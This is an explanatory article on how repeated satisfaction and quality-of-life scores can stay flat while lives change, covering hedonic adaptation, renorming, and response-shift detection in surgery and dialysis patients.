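# Hedonic adaptation, response shift and scale renorming in repeated satisfaction reports

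## How a satisfaction score can stay flat while a life changes

Satisfaction surveys ask people to rate their life, their health or a product, often on a scale from 0 to 10 or from one to five stars. Researchers repeat the question months or years later and treat the difference between the scores as progress or decline. An unchanged score is harder to interpret than it looks. Satisfaction may have risen and then drifted back. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, in which the effect of new circumstances fades even though the circumstances remain. People may also have begun to match numbers to feelings differently, which is scale renorming. Economists call it rescaling, and health researchers call it recalibration. It is one form of response shift, the health researchers' term for a change in what a person's self-evaluation means. People may also come to care about different things,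 or take the question to be about something else.

This matters because governments now use satisfaction scores to guide policy. The economists Prati and Senik note in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2026) that 85% of the OECD countries with a national well-being framework use life satisfaction. The British Treasury encourages officials to weigh a policy's costs and benefits by their effect on life satisfaction.

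A nurse might rate her satisfaction with her life from 0 to 10 in a survey every March. One year she answers 7. That summer she moves from temporary contracts to a permanent post with better pay. The next March she answers 7 again.

The simplest explanation is that the new post did not make her more satisfied, perhaps because money and security were never what bothered her. Or her satisfaction may have risen too little to change her score, since on a survey that takes only whole numbers, anything from about 6.5 to 7.5 comes out as a 7.

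Alternatively, she may have been happier for a while. She would have answered 8 in August, but by March the new post had become ordinary and she was back at 7. This is hedonic adaptation, which Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic adaptation*, define as a reduction in the emotional intensity of good and bad circumstances. Her two yearly answers would have been the same if she had never become happier, because the rise and fall both took place between interviews. The short-run version, a weakening response to one repeated stimulus such as a song on its tenth hearing, is called habituation.

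She may also still be as satisfied as she was in August but be rating it on a stricter scale. Her new colleagues have had secure jobs for years, and she has a better idea of how good a working life can get, so she now gives a 7 to what she used to give an 8.

Her priorities could have changed instead. Now that she no longer worries about the rent, work counts for less in her overall rating and her scarce free time counts for more. Or she may now take "your life" to include her father's failing health, when last year she thought only of her own situation. Several of these could happen at once.

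### Where the reference point enters

Some notation makes the difference between adaptation and renorming exact. Let c stand for the nurse's circumstances and h for her latent satisfaction, meaning how satisfied she is, whatever number she gives. LS is the reported score, the number itself. The rule by which she turns h into LS is her reporting function, f. The last ingredient is a reference point, a: the standard against which she judges, which could be her own past, her expectations or the lives of people around her. Prati and Senik use these pieces to write down both accounts. Under adaptation,

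LS = f(h(c, a))

and under renorming,

LS = f(h(c), a).

The two equations differ only in the position of one bracket. In the adaptation equation, the reference point is inside h, so a rising standard makes the nurse feel less satisfied with the same job, and she reports that feeling accurately. In the renorming equation, how she feels depends only on her circumstances, and the standard affects only the number she picks to report it. Prati and Senik describe this as the difference between people becoming harder to satisfy as things improve and people becoming more satisfied but grading more strictly.

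The simplest versions of the two equations predict the same scores, so scores cannot show which is right. The economist Richard Easterlin proposed that satisfaction is the gap between what people have and what they aspire to, or h = c − a. If people report h as it is, then LS = c − a. In the simplest renorming model, satisfaction equals circumstances, h = c, and people subtract their standard only when they answer, so again LS = c − a. If the nurse's circumstances and standard both rise by one point, her score stays flat under both models, but she feels a full point better only under the second.

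Even measuring the reference point directly would not distinguish adaptation from renorming. Stutzer (2004) came close to doing this with Swiss data and found, in a statistical model of life satisfaction, that people with higher income aspirations reported lower satisfaction. Prati and Senik point out that this result fits renorming as well as it fits adaptation. In the formulas above, a has a minus sign under both explanations.

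New Zealand admits some migrants by lottery, so researchers can compare winners with losers. Stillman and colleagues (2015) found that the winners had much higher real incomes after moving and placed themselves higher than they had been before the move, yet their well-being scores were no higher than those of the applicants who had lost. The researchers attributed the contradiction to renorming; Prati and Senik think rising aspirations could also explain it. In medicine, *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* describes an earlier study by Peeters and colleagues in which patients recovering from surgery had expected their quality of life to improve but reported no improvement. The ratings could not be used to tell whether the patients' forecast was wrong or their scale had moved.

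The distinction between adaptation and renorming matters even if no score can reveal it, because the two accounts differ on how satisfying a person's life is. Suppose the nurse's standard rises and nothing else in her life changes. On the adaptation account her days become less satisfying, while on the renorming account they are as satisfying as before and only her questionnaire answers change. Other evidence may bear on which is happening, such as how she compares this year with last when she rates both at once, or what number she gives to a fixed description of somebody else. Each of these methods relies on its own assumption. Both accounts can be true at once, since a rising standard can make her feel a little less satisfied and also make her grade more strictly. Prati and Senik do not try to say how much each contributes.

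### A scale that slides and stretches

Metres and kilograms have a physical unit. A step on a satisfaction scale has none, and the respondent has to supply its size. A much-used question, the Cantril ladder, makes this explicit: the top rung is the best possible life for you, the bottom rung the worst possible, and you say where you stand. Suppose people take that literally. They put their idea of the worst life at 0, their idea of the best life at 10, and divide the distance evenly. The reported score is then the share of the distance they have covered, times ten:

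LS = 10 × (h − h_min) / (h_max − h_min)

Write k for the latent satisfaction of the worst possible life, h_min, and d for the latent distance that one step covers, (h_max − h_min)/10. The formula shrinks to the linear reporting function that Prati and Senik use:

LS = (h − k) / d

By convention, k is 0 and d is 1 in the first survey year, so latent satisfaction equals the reported score that year, and later values of h are in units of that first scale. Similarly, economists express real GDP in the prices of a base year.

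Renorming now means a change in k or d. When d grows, the scale stretches. If the nurse's idea of the best possible life improves by 10% while her idea of the worst stays the same, then d = 1.1 and k = 0, and she reports a latent satisfaction of 8 as 8 / 1.1 ≈ 7.3 instead of 8. When k grows, the whole scale shifts up. If both ends rise by two points, then k = 2 and d = 1, and she reports the same latent 8 as 8 − 2 = 6. A shift lowers every answer by the same amount, whereas a stretch with a fixed bottom lowers high answers more than low ones. With d = 1.1, a latent 3 drops only to about 2.7.

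The nurse's pair of 7s fits many combinations of these quantities. A few of them, with the first year always at h = 7, k = 0, d = 1:

| What happened | Latent satisfaction, second year | k | d | Reported score, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gain, or a gain that faded | 7 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Gain, and the scale shifted up | 8 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Gain, and the scale stretched | 8 | 0 | 1.14 | 7 |
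| Gain, with some of both | 8 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 7 |
| Loss, and the scale shifted down | 6 | −1 | 1 | 7 |

The survey gives only one number for the second year, but three quantities are unknown. As the last row shows, we cannot even tell from the two scores whether she is better or worse off.

For evidence that people divide a scale evenly, Prati and Senik rely on a line of experiments that goes back to the economist Bernard van Praag. In one of them, van Praag and colleagues (1988) asked people to attach ages to five labels running from "young" to "old". The subjects divided the life expectancy of the time into five equal spans of 15 years. The same example illustrates how a scale can stretch. When a life lasts 75 years, "old" starts at 60. If lives lengthened to 90 years, each label would cover 18 years, and "old" would start at 72. A man of 65 would then be "somewhat old" instead of "old".

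The evidence is less direct for satisfaction. Prati and Senik cite a review that concluded that people treat scales with more than three options as roughly linear. That conclusion only covers how people use a scale at one moment. The model also requires the ends of the scale to shift with people's idea of the best and worst life, and nobody can tell from the answers what those ends are.

### Three ways an answer can change its meaning

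When a respondent's scale shifts or stretches, the question still means the same thing to them, but they use the numbers differently. Health researchers found that the meaning of the question can change too, and they divide response shift into recalibration, reprioritization and reconceptualization. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021) give an example of each in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*.

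Medical researchers call renorming "recalibration". For example, a man with chronic back pain rates it 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain he can imagine. After he has a kidney stone, he rates the same back pain 3, because he can now imagine much worse pain.

In reprioritization, a person judges her life by the same parts but weights them differently. After a car crash that leaves her with permanent motor damage, for example, friendships may come to matter more for her quality of life than physical ability does. Suppose the nurse rates work and money at 8 and free time at 6, and counts them equally, so she answers 7. The new post raises work and money to 10, but they now count for a quarter and free time for three quarters, so she answers 7 again (2.5 + 4.5). Her feelings haven't faded, and she uses the scale as she did before. Her score would have risen under either set of weights held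 constant, from 7 to 8 with the old weights and from 6.5 to 7 with the new ones. It stayed flat because she used the old weights in the first year and the new ones in the second.

Reconceptualization changes what a person thinks they are rating. Someone who has been through a depression may come to count exhaustion as part of mental health, where before she counted it as part of physical health. If she is still tired, her rating of her mental health can stay low while her mood recovers. Similarly, a customer rating "the service" at a restaurant might think of the waiter on one visit and the whole evening on the next.

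This problem is pressing for an optimizer, meaning a system or team that changes a product to raise a score. Suppose a company pays for faster customer support, and the average rating is 4.3 stars both before the change and six months after. If customers never cared about speed, the company should stop paying. If they are better served but have become stricter graders, stopping would remove a lasting benefit that the ratings no longer show. Withdrawing the faster service as a test would show whether customers cared about speed, because the rating would stay at 4.3 if they didn't. The test would not distinguish adaptation from renorming, because in both simple models above the score is circumstances minus standard, and it falls by the same amount when circumstances get worse. An optimizer that looks only at the score will treat a lasting gain as worthless and, where people tire of things quickly,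 may learn to prefer whatever is new.

### Where the terms come from

The oldest of these ideas is the hedonic treadmill, from a chapter by the psychologists Brickman and Campbell (1971), *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society*. According to Luhmann's *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well Being*, they held that people judge what they get against what they had before and what others have. A pay cheque larger than last year's can still disappoint if colleagues' cheques are larger. Brickman and Campbell concluded that pleasure as a goal is "an ever-receding illusion", and the only way out they offered was to give up evaluative judgments altogether. In the notation above, their theory is about h and does not address the reporting function.

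The work on reporting came from people who evaluated training programmes. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager (1976), who studied change in organizations, distinguished three kinds of change in questionnaire answers, which they called alpha, beta and gamma. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) illustrates them with employees who rate their managers before and after a course. In alpha change, the managers actually behave differently, and the employees use the same concept and scale as before. In beta change, the scale shifts, so an employee might give a certain behaviour a 2 in spring and the identical behaviour a 3 in autumn. In gamma change, the concept itself changes, so "peer leadership" means something different after the course. Beta change is now called recalibration, and gamma change is close to reconceptualization.

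Bedeian and colleagues also tried to measure the moved scale, with a model much like the one economists use now. They used a survey that asks how each item is now and how the respondent would like it to be. For each respondent, they fitted a straight line that predicts the second round of wishes from the first. An intercept other than zero meant that the whole scale had shifted, and a slope other than one meant that it had stretched or otherwise deformed. In the linear reporting function, the slope is 1/d and the intercept is −k/d. They then used the same line to adjust the first round of "how it is now" answers so that they could be compared with the second.

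Bedeian and colleagues treat any change in a person's ideal ratings as a change of scale or of concept, never as a real change. They take a weak correlation between the two rounds of ideal ratings as a warning that the concept has changed. But if someone came back from a course wanting one point more of everything, her two rounds would correlate perfectly, and the method would record a change of scale. She may simply have come to want more and feel its absence. The reference point is ambiguous here in the same way as in the two equations.

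Howard and colleagues coined "response shift" in 1979, in education research and independently of Golembiewski. As Vanier and colleagues retell it, they had evaluated a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. Howard argued that their internal standard for dogmatism had changed. He and his colleagues proposed the then-test, in which participants finish the programme, rate themselves as they are now, and then rate how they were at the start, presumably by the same standard. The difference between the original rating and the retrospective one is the response shift, and the difference between the two ratings made after the programme is its effect. Howard (1980), in *Response-Shift Bias*, added that a randomized experiment does not prevent this bias when the programme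 itself changes the standard. The control group keeps the old standard, so comparing the groups mixes the programme's effect with the change in standard.

*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives a numerical example. A patient, Bill, rated his pain 8 before radiotherapy and 5 after. Shown both scores, he says the 8 was too high and he would now rate that earlier pain 6, which reduces his improvement from three points to one. If his whole scale had shifted, the linear function gives an improvement of one point in his original units as well. If it had stretched from a fixed zero, then d = 8/6, and the improvement is 1.33 of the original points. The then-test therefore depends on an assumption about how the scale moved, and even more on memory. Bill may misremember his earlier pain, or infer it from how he feels now and how much he thinks the treatment should have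 helped.

In 1999 Sprangers and Schwartz joined the two traditions in a definition that gave health research its three forms of response shift. They defined response shift as a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation, through changed internal standards, changed values or a redefinition of the thing evaluated. This broad definition places the shift in the respondent's mind, whether or not it affects a score.

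Vanier and colleagues narrowed it in 2021. They define response shift by its effect on measurement: it is present when the observed change in scores is not fully explained by the change in the thing the questionnaire is meant to measure, which they call target change. They write this as a statement about probabilities:

ψ₁(observed change | target change) ≠ ψ₂(observed change | target change, other variables)

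Each side of the equation is a distribution of score changes. Once you know how much somebody's quality of life has changed, nothing else about her should help you predict the change in her score. If knowing that she has been through a serious illness does help, something besides quality of life is affecting the score. This definition leaves out the three forms, which instead explain how the gap between the two sides can arise.

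That condition alone is too broad, because a wish to please the doctor could produce the same gap. Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, therefore define response shift as a gap caused by a change in the meaning of the evaluation. They also distinguish it from adaptation, a term they use for all the ways people accommodate a change in health, which is broader than its use in research on the hedonic treadmill. A patient who copes better with her fatigue after a mindfulness course has adapted. If she uses the fatigue scale as she did before, her better score is correct and there is no response shift.

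The stricter definition makes response shift harder to demonstrate. Sprangers and colleagues concede that no existing quantitative method can show unequivocally that its results reflect a change in meaning. A statistical test can find the gap, but learning what patients meant by their answers takes other evidence. The authors call for more qualitative research into how people arrive at those answers.

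## How changed meanings were detected in cancer patients' answers before and after surgery

A survey with one satisfaction question gives a researcher a single number per round and nothing to check it against. Health questionnaires ask several related questions, and the answers tend to change together. A patient whose physical health declines usually walks less far, gets less done and has more pain. If all of those answers get worse between two rounds except the one about pain, something other than her physical health has probably affected the pain answer. The Amsterdam methodologist Frans Oort used this idea to develop a statistical procedure in *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change* (2005). Oort, Visser and Sprangers (2005) then tried it on 170 people with newly diagnosed cancer who were about to have major surgery, in *An application of structural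 equation modeling to detect response shifts*.

The patients had four kinds of cancer. Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2017), who reanalysed the same data in *The Impact of Response Shift on the Assessment of Change*, list 29 patients who had a lobe of a lung or the whole lung removed, 43 who had surgery on the pancreas, 46 who had surgery on the oesophagus, and 52 who had a hysterectomy for cervical cancer. All of them answered the SF-36 (a general health survey) and a short fatigue inventory before surgery and again three months afterwards. Together the questionnaires give nine scale scores, on subjects ranging from pain to social life. A higher score always means better health, so a high pain score means little pain.

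### What the model assumes about an answer

Structural equation modelling is a family of methods for estimating something nobody can observe, such as a patient's general physical health, from several things that somebody can. Oort's model treats each scale score as

x = τ + λξ + ε

Here x is the score, say for pain. The latent factor ξ is the patient's general physical health, which also affects scores on other physical scales. The loading λ is how many points the score changes when the factor changes by one unit. The intercept τ is the expected score for a patient whose factor is zero, which by convention is the average patient before surgery. The error ε covers influences specific to that scale and chance effects, such as a bad night before the questionnaire.

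Verdam and colleagues use three factors for the surgery patients. Physical health affects the scores for physical functioning, pain, limits on daily tasks and social functioning. Mental health affects mood, emotional limits on daily tasks and social functioning. General fitness affects vitality, fatigue and patients' views of their general health. Some scales, such as social functioning, depend on two factors and have a loading for each.

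Across many patients the errors average out to zero, so the average score is τ + λκ, where κ is the average of the factor. With 1 for the round before surgery and 2 for the round after, the change in the average score splits into three pieces:

change in x = (τ₂ − τ₁) + (λ₂ − λ₁)κ₂ + λ₁(κ₂ − κ₁)

The first piece comes from a changed intercept, the second from a changed loading, and the third from a change in the patients' health, which Oort calls true change.

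Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average pain score before surgery is 3.0 and the loading is 0.8. Physical health then falls by half a unit, so κ₂ is −0.5. If nothing else changes, the average drops by 0.4 to 2.6. If the intercept also rises to 3.2 and the loading to 1.0, the average after surgery is 3.2 − 0.5 = 2.7. The higher intercept raises the average by 0.2, the higher loading lowers it by 0.1 and worse health lowers it by 0.4, which gives the observed drop of 0.3.

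Oort links each of these changes to a form of response shift:

| What differs between the two rounds | How Oort interprets it |
|---|---|
| Which scales load on a factor at all | Reconceptualization |
| The size of a loading | Reprioritization |
| An intercept | Recalibration by the same amount at every level of health |
| The variance of the error | Recalibration by an amount that depends on the level of health |
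| The average of the factor | True change |

A loading that changes from zero to nonzero means the concept has gained a part. A larger loading means a part is now more strongly related to the whole. A higher intercept means patients give the same state of health a better score than before.

These labels are partly conventions. In the linear reporting function, stretching the scale by a factor d also divides the loading by d. An analyst who follows the table would call the smaller loading reprioritization, although only the scale has changed. The error variance would shrink too, which could help reveal the stretch, but the shrinkage may be hard to detect with 170 patients.

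### Constraining, testing and freeing

Measurement invariance means that the loadings, intercepts and error variances stay the same from one round to the next. If it holds, patients with equal health get equal scores on average, no matter when they answer. Oort's procedure tests whether it holds.

The analyst first fits the model to both rounds without requiring any parameters to be equal between them, to check whether the factors describe the answers at all. She then forces every loading, intercept and error variance to be equal in the two rounds. This second model assumes no response shift, because only the patients' health can differ between rounds. Forcing equality always makes the fit somewhat worse, so she uses a chi-square test to check whether it is worse by more than chance would explain.

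If holding the parameters equal before and after surgery worsens the model's fit, the analyst frees them one at a time, keeping each change that improves the fit, until no further change helps. Each parameter she frees in the final model is a possible response shift. She then estimates true change by comparing that model's factor averages before and after surgery.

*Response Shift After Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Targeting Severe Fatigue* reports test results from a trial in people with chronic fatigue syndrome. When the analysts imposed 28 equality constraints, the chi-square statistic rose by 45.79. Chance alone would produce an average rise of about 28, and a rise as large as 45.79 only about 2% of the time. The analysts traced part of the misfit to the item "Physically, I feel exhausted". Its loading had changed in the group that received therapy (a chi-square difference of 10.19 for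 one parameter) but not detectably in the control group (0.53). After therapy, the item was less strongly related to the severity of a patient's fatigue, so scores on it improved less than the other items would predict. Both groups had answered the questionnaire twice, so repetition alone is unlikely to have caused the shift.

### What had changed three months after surgery

Oort and colleagues found signs of response shift in five of the surgery patients' scales. The patients had recalibrated the scales for pain, limits on daily tasks and vitality, reprioritized social functioning, and reconceptualized general health. After allowing for these shifts, the researchers found that the patients' physical health and fitness had worsened and their mental health had improved.

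The 2017 reanalysis gives the full split for every scale. It uses a slightly different model, in which the shift in vitality disappears. The figures below are effect sizes, meaning the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Scale | Observed change | Response shift | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical functioning | −0.51 | none found | −0.51 |
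| Limits on daily tasks | −0.28 | +0.19 (recalibration) | −0.47 |
| Pain | −0.25 | +0.17 (recalibration) | −0.42 |
| Social functioning | −0.09 | −0.10 (reprioritization) | +0.01 |
| General health | −0.01 | +0.14 (reconceptualization) | −0.15 |
| Mental health | +0.37 | none found | +0.37 |

Before surgery, patients' answers about their general health were related to their fitness. Afterwards, the answers were also related to their mental health. Because mental health had improved, this raised the average answer and offset a small loss. The observed change was only −0.01, so anyone who looked at it alone would conclude that nothing had happened.

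Social functioning was almost flat for another reason. Worse physical health lowered it and better mental health raised it, and the two effects nearly cancelled, leaving a true change of +0.01. A score can therefore stay flat while patients' health changes, even when their scales and priorities stay the same.

The shifts in pain and daily tasks made physical health seem to decline less after the operation than the model estimates it did. Verdam and colleagues get an effect of −0.59 for overall physical health when they ignore response shift and −0.72 when they account for it. Under their assumption that changes follow a normal distribution, −0.72 means that about 23% of patients improved, while −0.59 would mean 28%. For mental health, accounting for response shift changes the effect only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.48.

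In the 2005 analysis, the adjustment changed the estimated loss of physical health from medium to large. In the reanalysis, the estimate is medium both before and after adjustment. The results differ less than these labels suggest, because the cutoff between medium and large is 0.8 and both papers describe the response shifts as small. Still, two reasonable models of the same 170 people produced different numbers of shifts, five in one and four in the other. Oort and colleagues discuss how far subjective decisions guide the procedure, and Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2021) later wrote a guide to the sequence of choices an analyst has to make, *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift*.

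### Where the model can go wrong

The patients' pain score held up better than their physical health would predict. People who have been through a major operation may call an ache mild that they would once have called bad. But surgery patients also get painkillers, which would improve the pain score by reducing pain, without doing much for anyone's ability to climb stairs. Similarly, a patient on sick leave has fewer daily tasks in which to feel limited. The model would give a raised intercept in all of these cases, which illustrates the warning by Sprangers and colleagues that no quantitative method can, on its own, attribute its result to changed meaning.

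A larger loading shows that social functioning and physical health were more closely related after surgery, but this also has more than one possible explanation. Patients may have come to care more about the connection, or a person's social life may depend more on her body when she is weak than when she is healthy.

The method can also miss response shift altogether. If patients become more lenient on every physical scale, so that each intercept rises by the scale's loading times some amount c, the average score on a scale becomes τ + λc + λκ, which equals τ + λ(κ + c). The analyst would see the same averages if everyone's physical health had improved by c. She can detect only scales that shift differently from the others, so most scales have to remain stable. If someone's whole idea of a good life has changed, as in the economists' account of renorming, there may be no stable answer to compare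 the others with. A single life-satisfaction question doesn't give her a second answer to compare.

The surgery data barely meet this condition. Of the four scales that measure physical health, only physical functioning had not shifted, so the estimate of −0.72 depends heavily on that scale. If patients had become stricter about their physical functioning and kept their old standards for pain and daily tasks, the true loss would be smaller. That seems less likely because the physical functioning questions concern concrete activities such as walking and climbing stairs, but this judgment is based on the questions, not on the model's fit.

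The results also describe the group better than any individual in it. According to Verdam and colleagues, the method detects a shift only when most patients have undergone it. If half the patients became one point stricter about pain and half became one point more lenient, the average intercept would not change. A shift confined to the 29 lung patients could easily go undetected among the other 141. And a doctor can't subtract 0.17 from one patient's score, because nobody knows whether that patient shifted.

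Testa, Di Cuonzo and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in health-related quality of life measures*, question the causal direction in Oort's model. Oort treats the latent factor as the cause of the answers, so poor quality of life would make a patient report pain. For many items the reverse is more natural, as when pain makes a patient's quality of life poor. Testa and colleagues therefore propose a model in which the items make up the factor. It has tests for reprioritization and reconceptualization but none for recalibration, which was the most common shift among the surgery patients. A researcher who accepts their argument for the pain scale has no test to show that patients rated pain by a different standard.

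Whether any of these shifts should be called bias is a separate question. In *Structural equation modeling of health-related quality-of-life data*, King-Kallimanis, Oort and colleagues (2009) distinguish bias in measuring quality of life from bias in explaining it.

### Rating the past a second time

The then-test, in which people re-rate their earlier state, does not require a model of the questionnaire. Besides the dogmatism programme, Howard and colleagues studied courses in leadership and staff appraisal. They suspected that a good course teaches people how little they knew when they signed up, and that their first self-rating is therefore the inaccurate one.

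A manager might rate her leadership 6 out of 10 both before and after a course. If the trainer then asks her to re-rate how good she was before the course, she might say 4. The observed change is 6 − 6 = 0, which is the sum of the recalibration (4 − 6 = −2) and the adjusted change (6 − 4 = +2). On this account, the course improved her leadership, but her original ratings didn't show it because she judged herself by a stricter standard afterwards.

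In principle, the then-test could also help distinguish adaptation from renorming. If the nurse with the permanent post was happier only for a while, she should still rate last year a 7. If she is still happier but grades more strictly, she should now rate last year a 6. But this only works if she recalls how she felt. If she instead judges her old contract by what she expects from a job today, she may say 6 even though her satisfaction has returned to its earlier level. Economists who use recalled satisfaction in national surveys face the same difficulty.

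The then-test's main weakness is still its reliance on memory. If the manager was a 6 all along, and rates her earlier self a 4 only because she believes courses help, her true gain is zero.

Howard responded by adding a control group. As Vanier and colleagues describe it, he inferred a response shift only if the gap between the original and retrospective ratings was significantly larger among people who had taken the training than among those who had not. Both groups have to remember equally far back, so forgetting should affect both gaps about equally. The comparison protects less well against distortions that come from the training itself. For example, a manager who gave up three weekends for a course has a motive, which an untrained colleague lacks, to remember a worse starting point.

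Another reply is to test the assumption. *Response shift detection through then-test and structural equation modelling* (2012) does this by analysing the retrospective answers with the same kind of model as the ordinary ones. If a scale has different intercepts for "now" and "then" although patients answered both on the same day, they did not apply one standard to both, and subtracting one score from the other no longer has a clear meaning. Equal intercepts would support the assumption of a single standard, but they would not prove that the patients remembered correctly.

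### Other ways to find a changed meaning

Item response models apply Oort's logic to single answers. They estimate, for example, how tired someone has to be before she chooses "often" over "sometimes". If that threshold moves between rounds, researchers infer recalibration. If an item becomes better or worse at distinguishing tired people from rested ones, they infer reprioritization. The Rasch model, a simpler item response model, assumes that all items distinguish them equally well, so it can detect only recalibration.

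Individualized methods let patients choose which areas of life to rate. In one such method, the SEIQoL, a patient names the five areas that matter most to her, rates each and divides 100 points among them. If she names a new area in the second round, that counts as reconceptualization, and if she divides the points differently, that counts as reprioritization. This measures people's priorities more directly than a factor loading does, though someone may name different areas because different things came to mind that day.

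A variant of the Cantril ladder similarly measures how the ends of the scale shift. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (2023), a review by the Response Shift – in Sync Working Group, describes studies in which patients put their best and worst imaginable lives into words, then place those old descriptions on their new scale at the second interview. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 10, a patient still rates the old worst life 1 but now rates the old best life only 8.5. If the old scale was evenly spaced, an old 7 lies two thirds of the way from 1 to 8.5, which makes it a 6 on the new scale. A patient who answers 7 both times has therefore gained a point on the new scale. The method gives values for the two ends that the linear reporting function leaves unknown, provided that the patient can still imagine the old best and worst lives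 as she did at the first interview.

Appraisal interviews ask how a patient arrived at her answer. They rest on a model by Rapkin and Schwartz, which Vanier and colleagues summarize. To rate her pain, a patient has to decide what counts as pain, choose which occasions to consider, compare them with a standard and combine the results. She might think of the past few days or only of the times when pain stopped her from working, and her standard might be the worst pain of her life or what the doctor told her to expect. A change of standard corresponds to recalibration, and a change in what counts corresponds to reconceptualization. Researchers have turned the interview into questionnaires, but Sprangers and colleagues doubt that these work, because the answers mix how people judge their quality of life with how good it is. They also doubt that a form at the end of a long survey can show how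 someone arrived at each of dozens of earlier answers.

### How common the shifts are, and how large

The 2023 review covers 150 studies, of which 130 (87%) detected a response shift. That percentage is less impressive than it looks because the studies ran 4,868 tests, or about 32 each. Even if response shift didn't exist, a study with 32 independent tests at the usual 5% level would have about an 80% chance of at least one positive result. The share of individual tests that were positive, 16%, is more informative. It is well above 5%, so chance doesn't fully explain the positive results, but most tests detected no response shift.

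The share depends heavily on the method:

| Method and type of shift | Tests | Share that detected a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Then-test, recalibration | 1,004 | 39% |
| Structural equation models, recalibration | 986 | 16% |
| Structural equation models, reprioritization or reconceptualization | 2,153 | 4% |

False alarms alone could account for the last row if the analysts had tested each parameter separately at the 5% level. Many analysts run an overall test first, which reduces false alarms, so some of these shifts are probably real. But at least from this method, the evidence for changed priorities and changed concepts is much weaker than the evidence for changed standards. The high rate for the then-test could mean that it is more sensitive, or that many of those studies counted faulty memory as response shift.

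Recalibration was typically small, with a median effect size of 0.22 for both the then-test and structural equation models. The medians match partly because effect sizes were reported differently for the two methods. Nearly all the sizes from structural equation models (99%) belong to shifts that an analyst had detected, whereas the then-test sizes include many comparisons in which nobody found a shift. Medians for reprioritization and reconceptualization rarely exceeded 0.15. Recalibration of pain was more common than average (56% of 104 tests) and somewhat larger, with a median of 0.33. The surgery patients' shifts of 0.17 and 0.19 are ordinary in size compared with these medians.

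A shift of 0.22 is still about as large as what is conventionally called a small treatment effect, so it could hide one or create the appearance of one. Verdam, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes*, reviewed 173 studies to see how often allowing for response shift changed the conclusion about a change in health. Only 89 studies gave enough information to tell. In 61 of those (69%) at least one conclusion changed, and of the 502 separate results in them, 207 (41%) changed.

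A result counts as changed here if it becomes or stops being statistically significant, crosses a conventional line such as the one between medium and large effects, or leads to a different decision. By this standard, the 2005 analysis of the surgery patients shows an impact on physical health, while the reanalysis, which gave −0.59 and −0.72, does not. Gillison and colleagues found that adolescents' mood and emotions got worse, but after they adjusted for a small response shift, the change became an improvement. Müller and colleagues found response shift in fatigue scores after cognitive behavioural therapy, but the treatment effects kept their size and significance. Addington-Hall and colleagues found no significant response shift, yet their patients' change in quality of life was significant only when they used the then-test as the starting point.

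The same group of researchers has also followed up its call for work on how patients reach their answers. Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues (2026), in *Response shifting*, brought together the qualitative research on response shift. Huang, Rohde and Baker (2025), in *Advancing response-shift assessment*, report on a quality-of-life research society's meetings about how to build response-shift assessment into routine clinical care. Oort's procedure is still being applied to new groups, and *Abstracts Presented at the 32nd Annual Conference*, from the same society, includes its use on a survey of 1,245 older people with HIV, alongside a Rasch model for single items.

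*Statistics is not measurement* (2025), a paper from outside the field, makes a more basic criticism. It attacks the way psychologists use rating scales and statistical models, but treats research on patients' self-ratings as a partial exception. Researchers in that field accept that patients judge by their own criteria and that these criteria change, which helps explain why ratings often move without a matching change in health. If the title's claim is right, it also applies to Oort's latent factor. The factor summarizes what several answers have in common, and calling its movement "true change" is an interpretation that the statistics cannot supply.

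It is also still unclear how much response shift matters for treatment. Verdam and colleagues found that allowing for it changed a decision, such as whether a therapy counts as effective, in 8% of the studies with enough information and 2% of the results. Those figures are low partly because researchers rarely checked whether decisions changed.

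## Whether dialysis patients' high ratings are biased or true

People with serious illnesses tend to rate their lives higher than healthy people expect. In 1978 Sackett and Torrance found that dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39 for them. The patients may be rating their lives too generously, or they may be living better than healthy people imagine.

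The answer affects how a health service spends its money, because using patients' ratings instead of the public's makes dialysis look more valuable and a cure less valuable. If the service scores death as 0 and full health as 1, keeping someone alive on dialysis for ten years is worth 5.6 healthy years by the patients' figure and 3.9 by the public's. Curing that person's kidney disease would add 4.4 healthy years over the same decade by the patients' figure and 6.1 by the public's.

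### A week of recorded moods

Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, recorded patients' moods as they happened, so that the results would not depend on how patients summed up their lives. Hemodialysis uses a machine to filter the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, usually three times a week for about three hours each time. Patients must also limit salt, meat and fluids.

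The researchers compared 49 patients from dialysis centres around Ann Arbor, Michigan, with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and similar age and education. The patients had been on dialysis for 3.3 years on average, and all for at least three months. For a week, everyone carried a palmtop computer that beeped at a random moment in each 90-minute or two-hour stretch of the day. At each beep, participants rated how they had felt just before it, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Each person answered about 40 times.

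Before and after that week, they also estimated how much of their time they spent in each mood. At the end, both groups read a description of life on dialysis and estimated what their moods would be in that life. The patients also imagined never having had kidney disease. The average moods were:

| | Patients | Healthy controls |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled for the same week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
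| Estimated for a typical week (after the study) | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagined for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined for life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The difference in recorded mood, 0.13, could be due to chance (p = 0.16), but this doesn't show that the groups were equally happy. The reported test result implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.32, so the patients' mood could have been about a third of a point lower. The controls expected dialysis to lower their mood by 1.05 points from a typical week, more than three times as much. The description of dialysis was probably not too grim, since the mood patients estimated for it was close to that of their own typical week.

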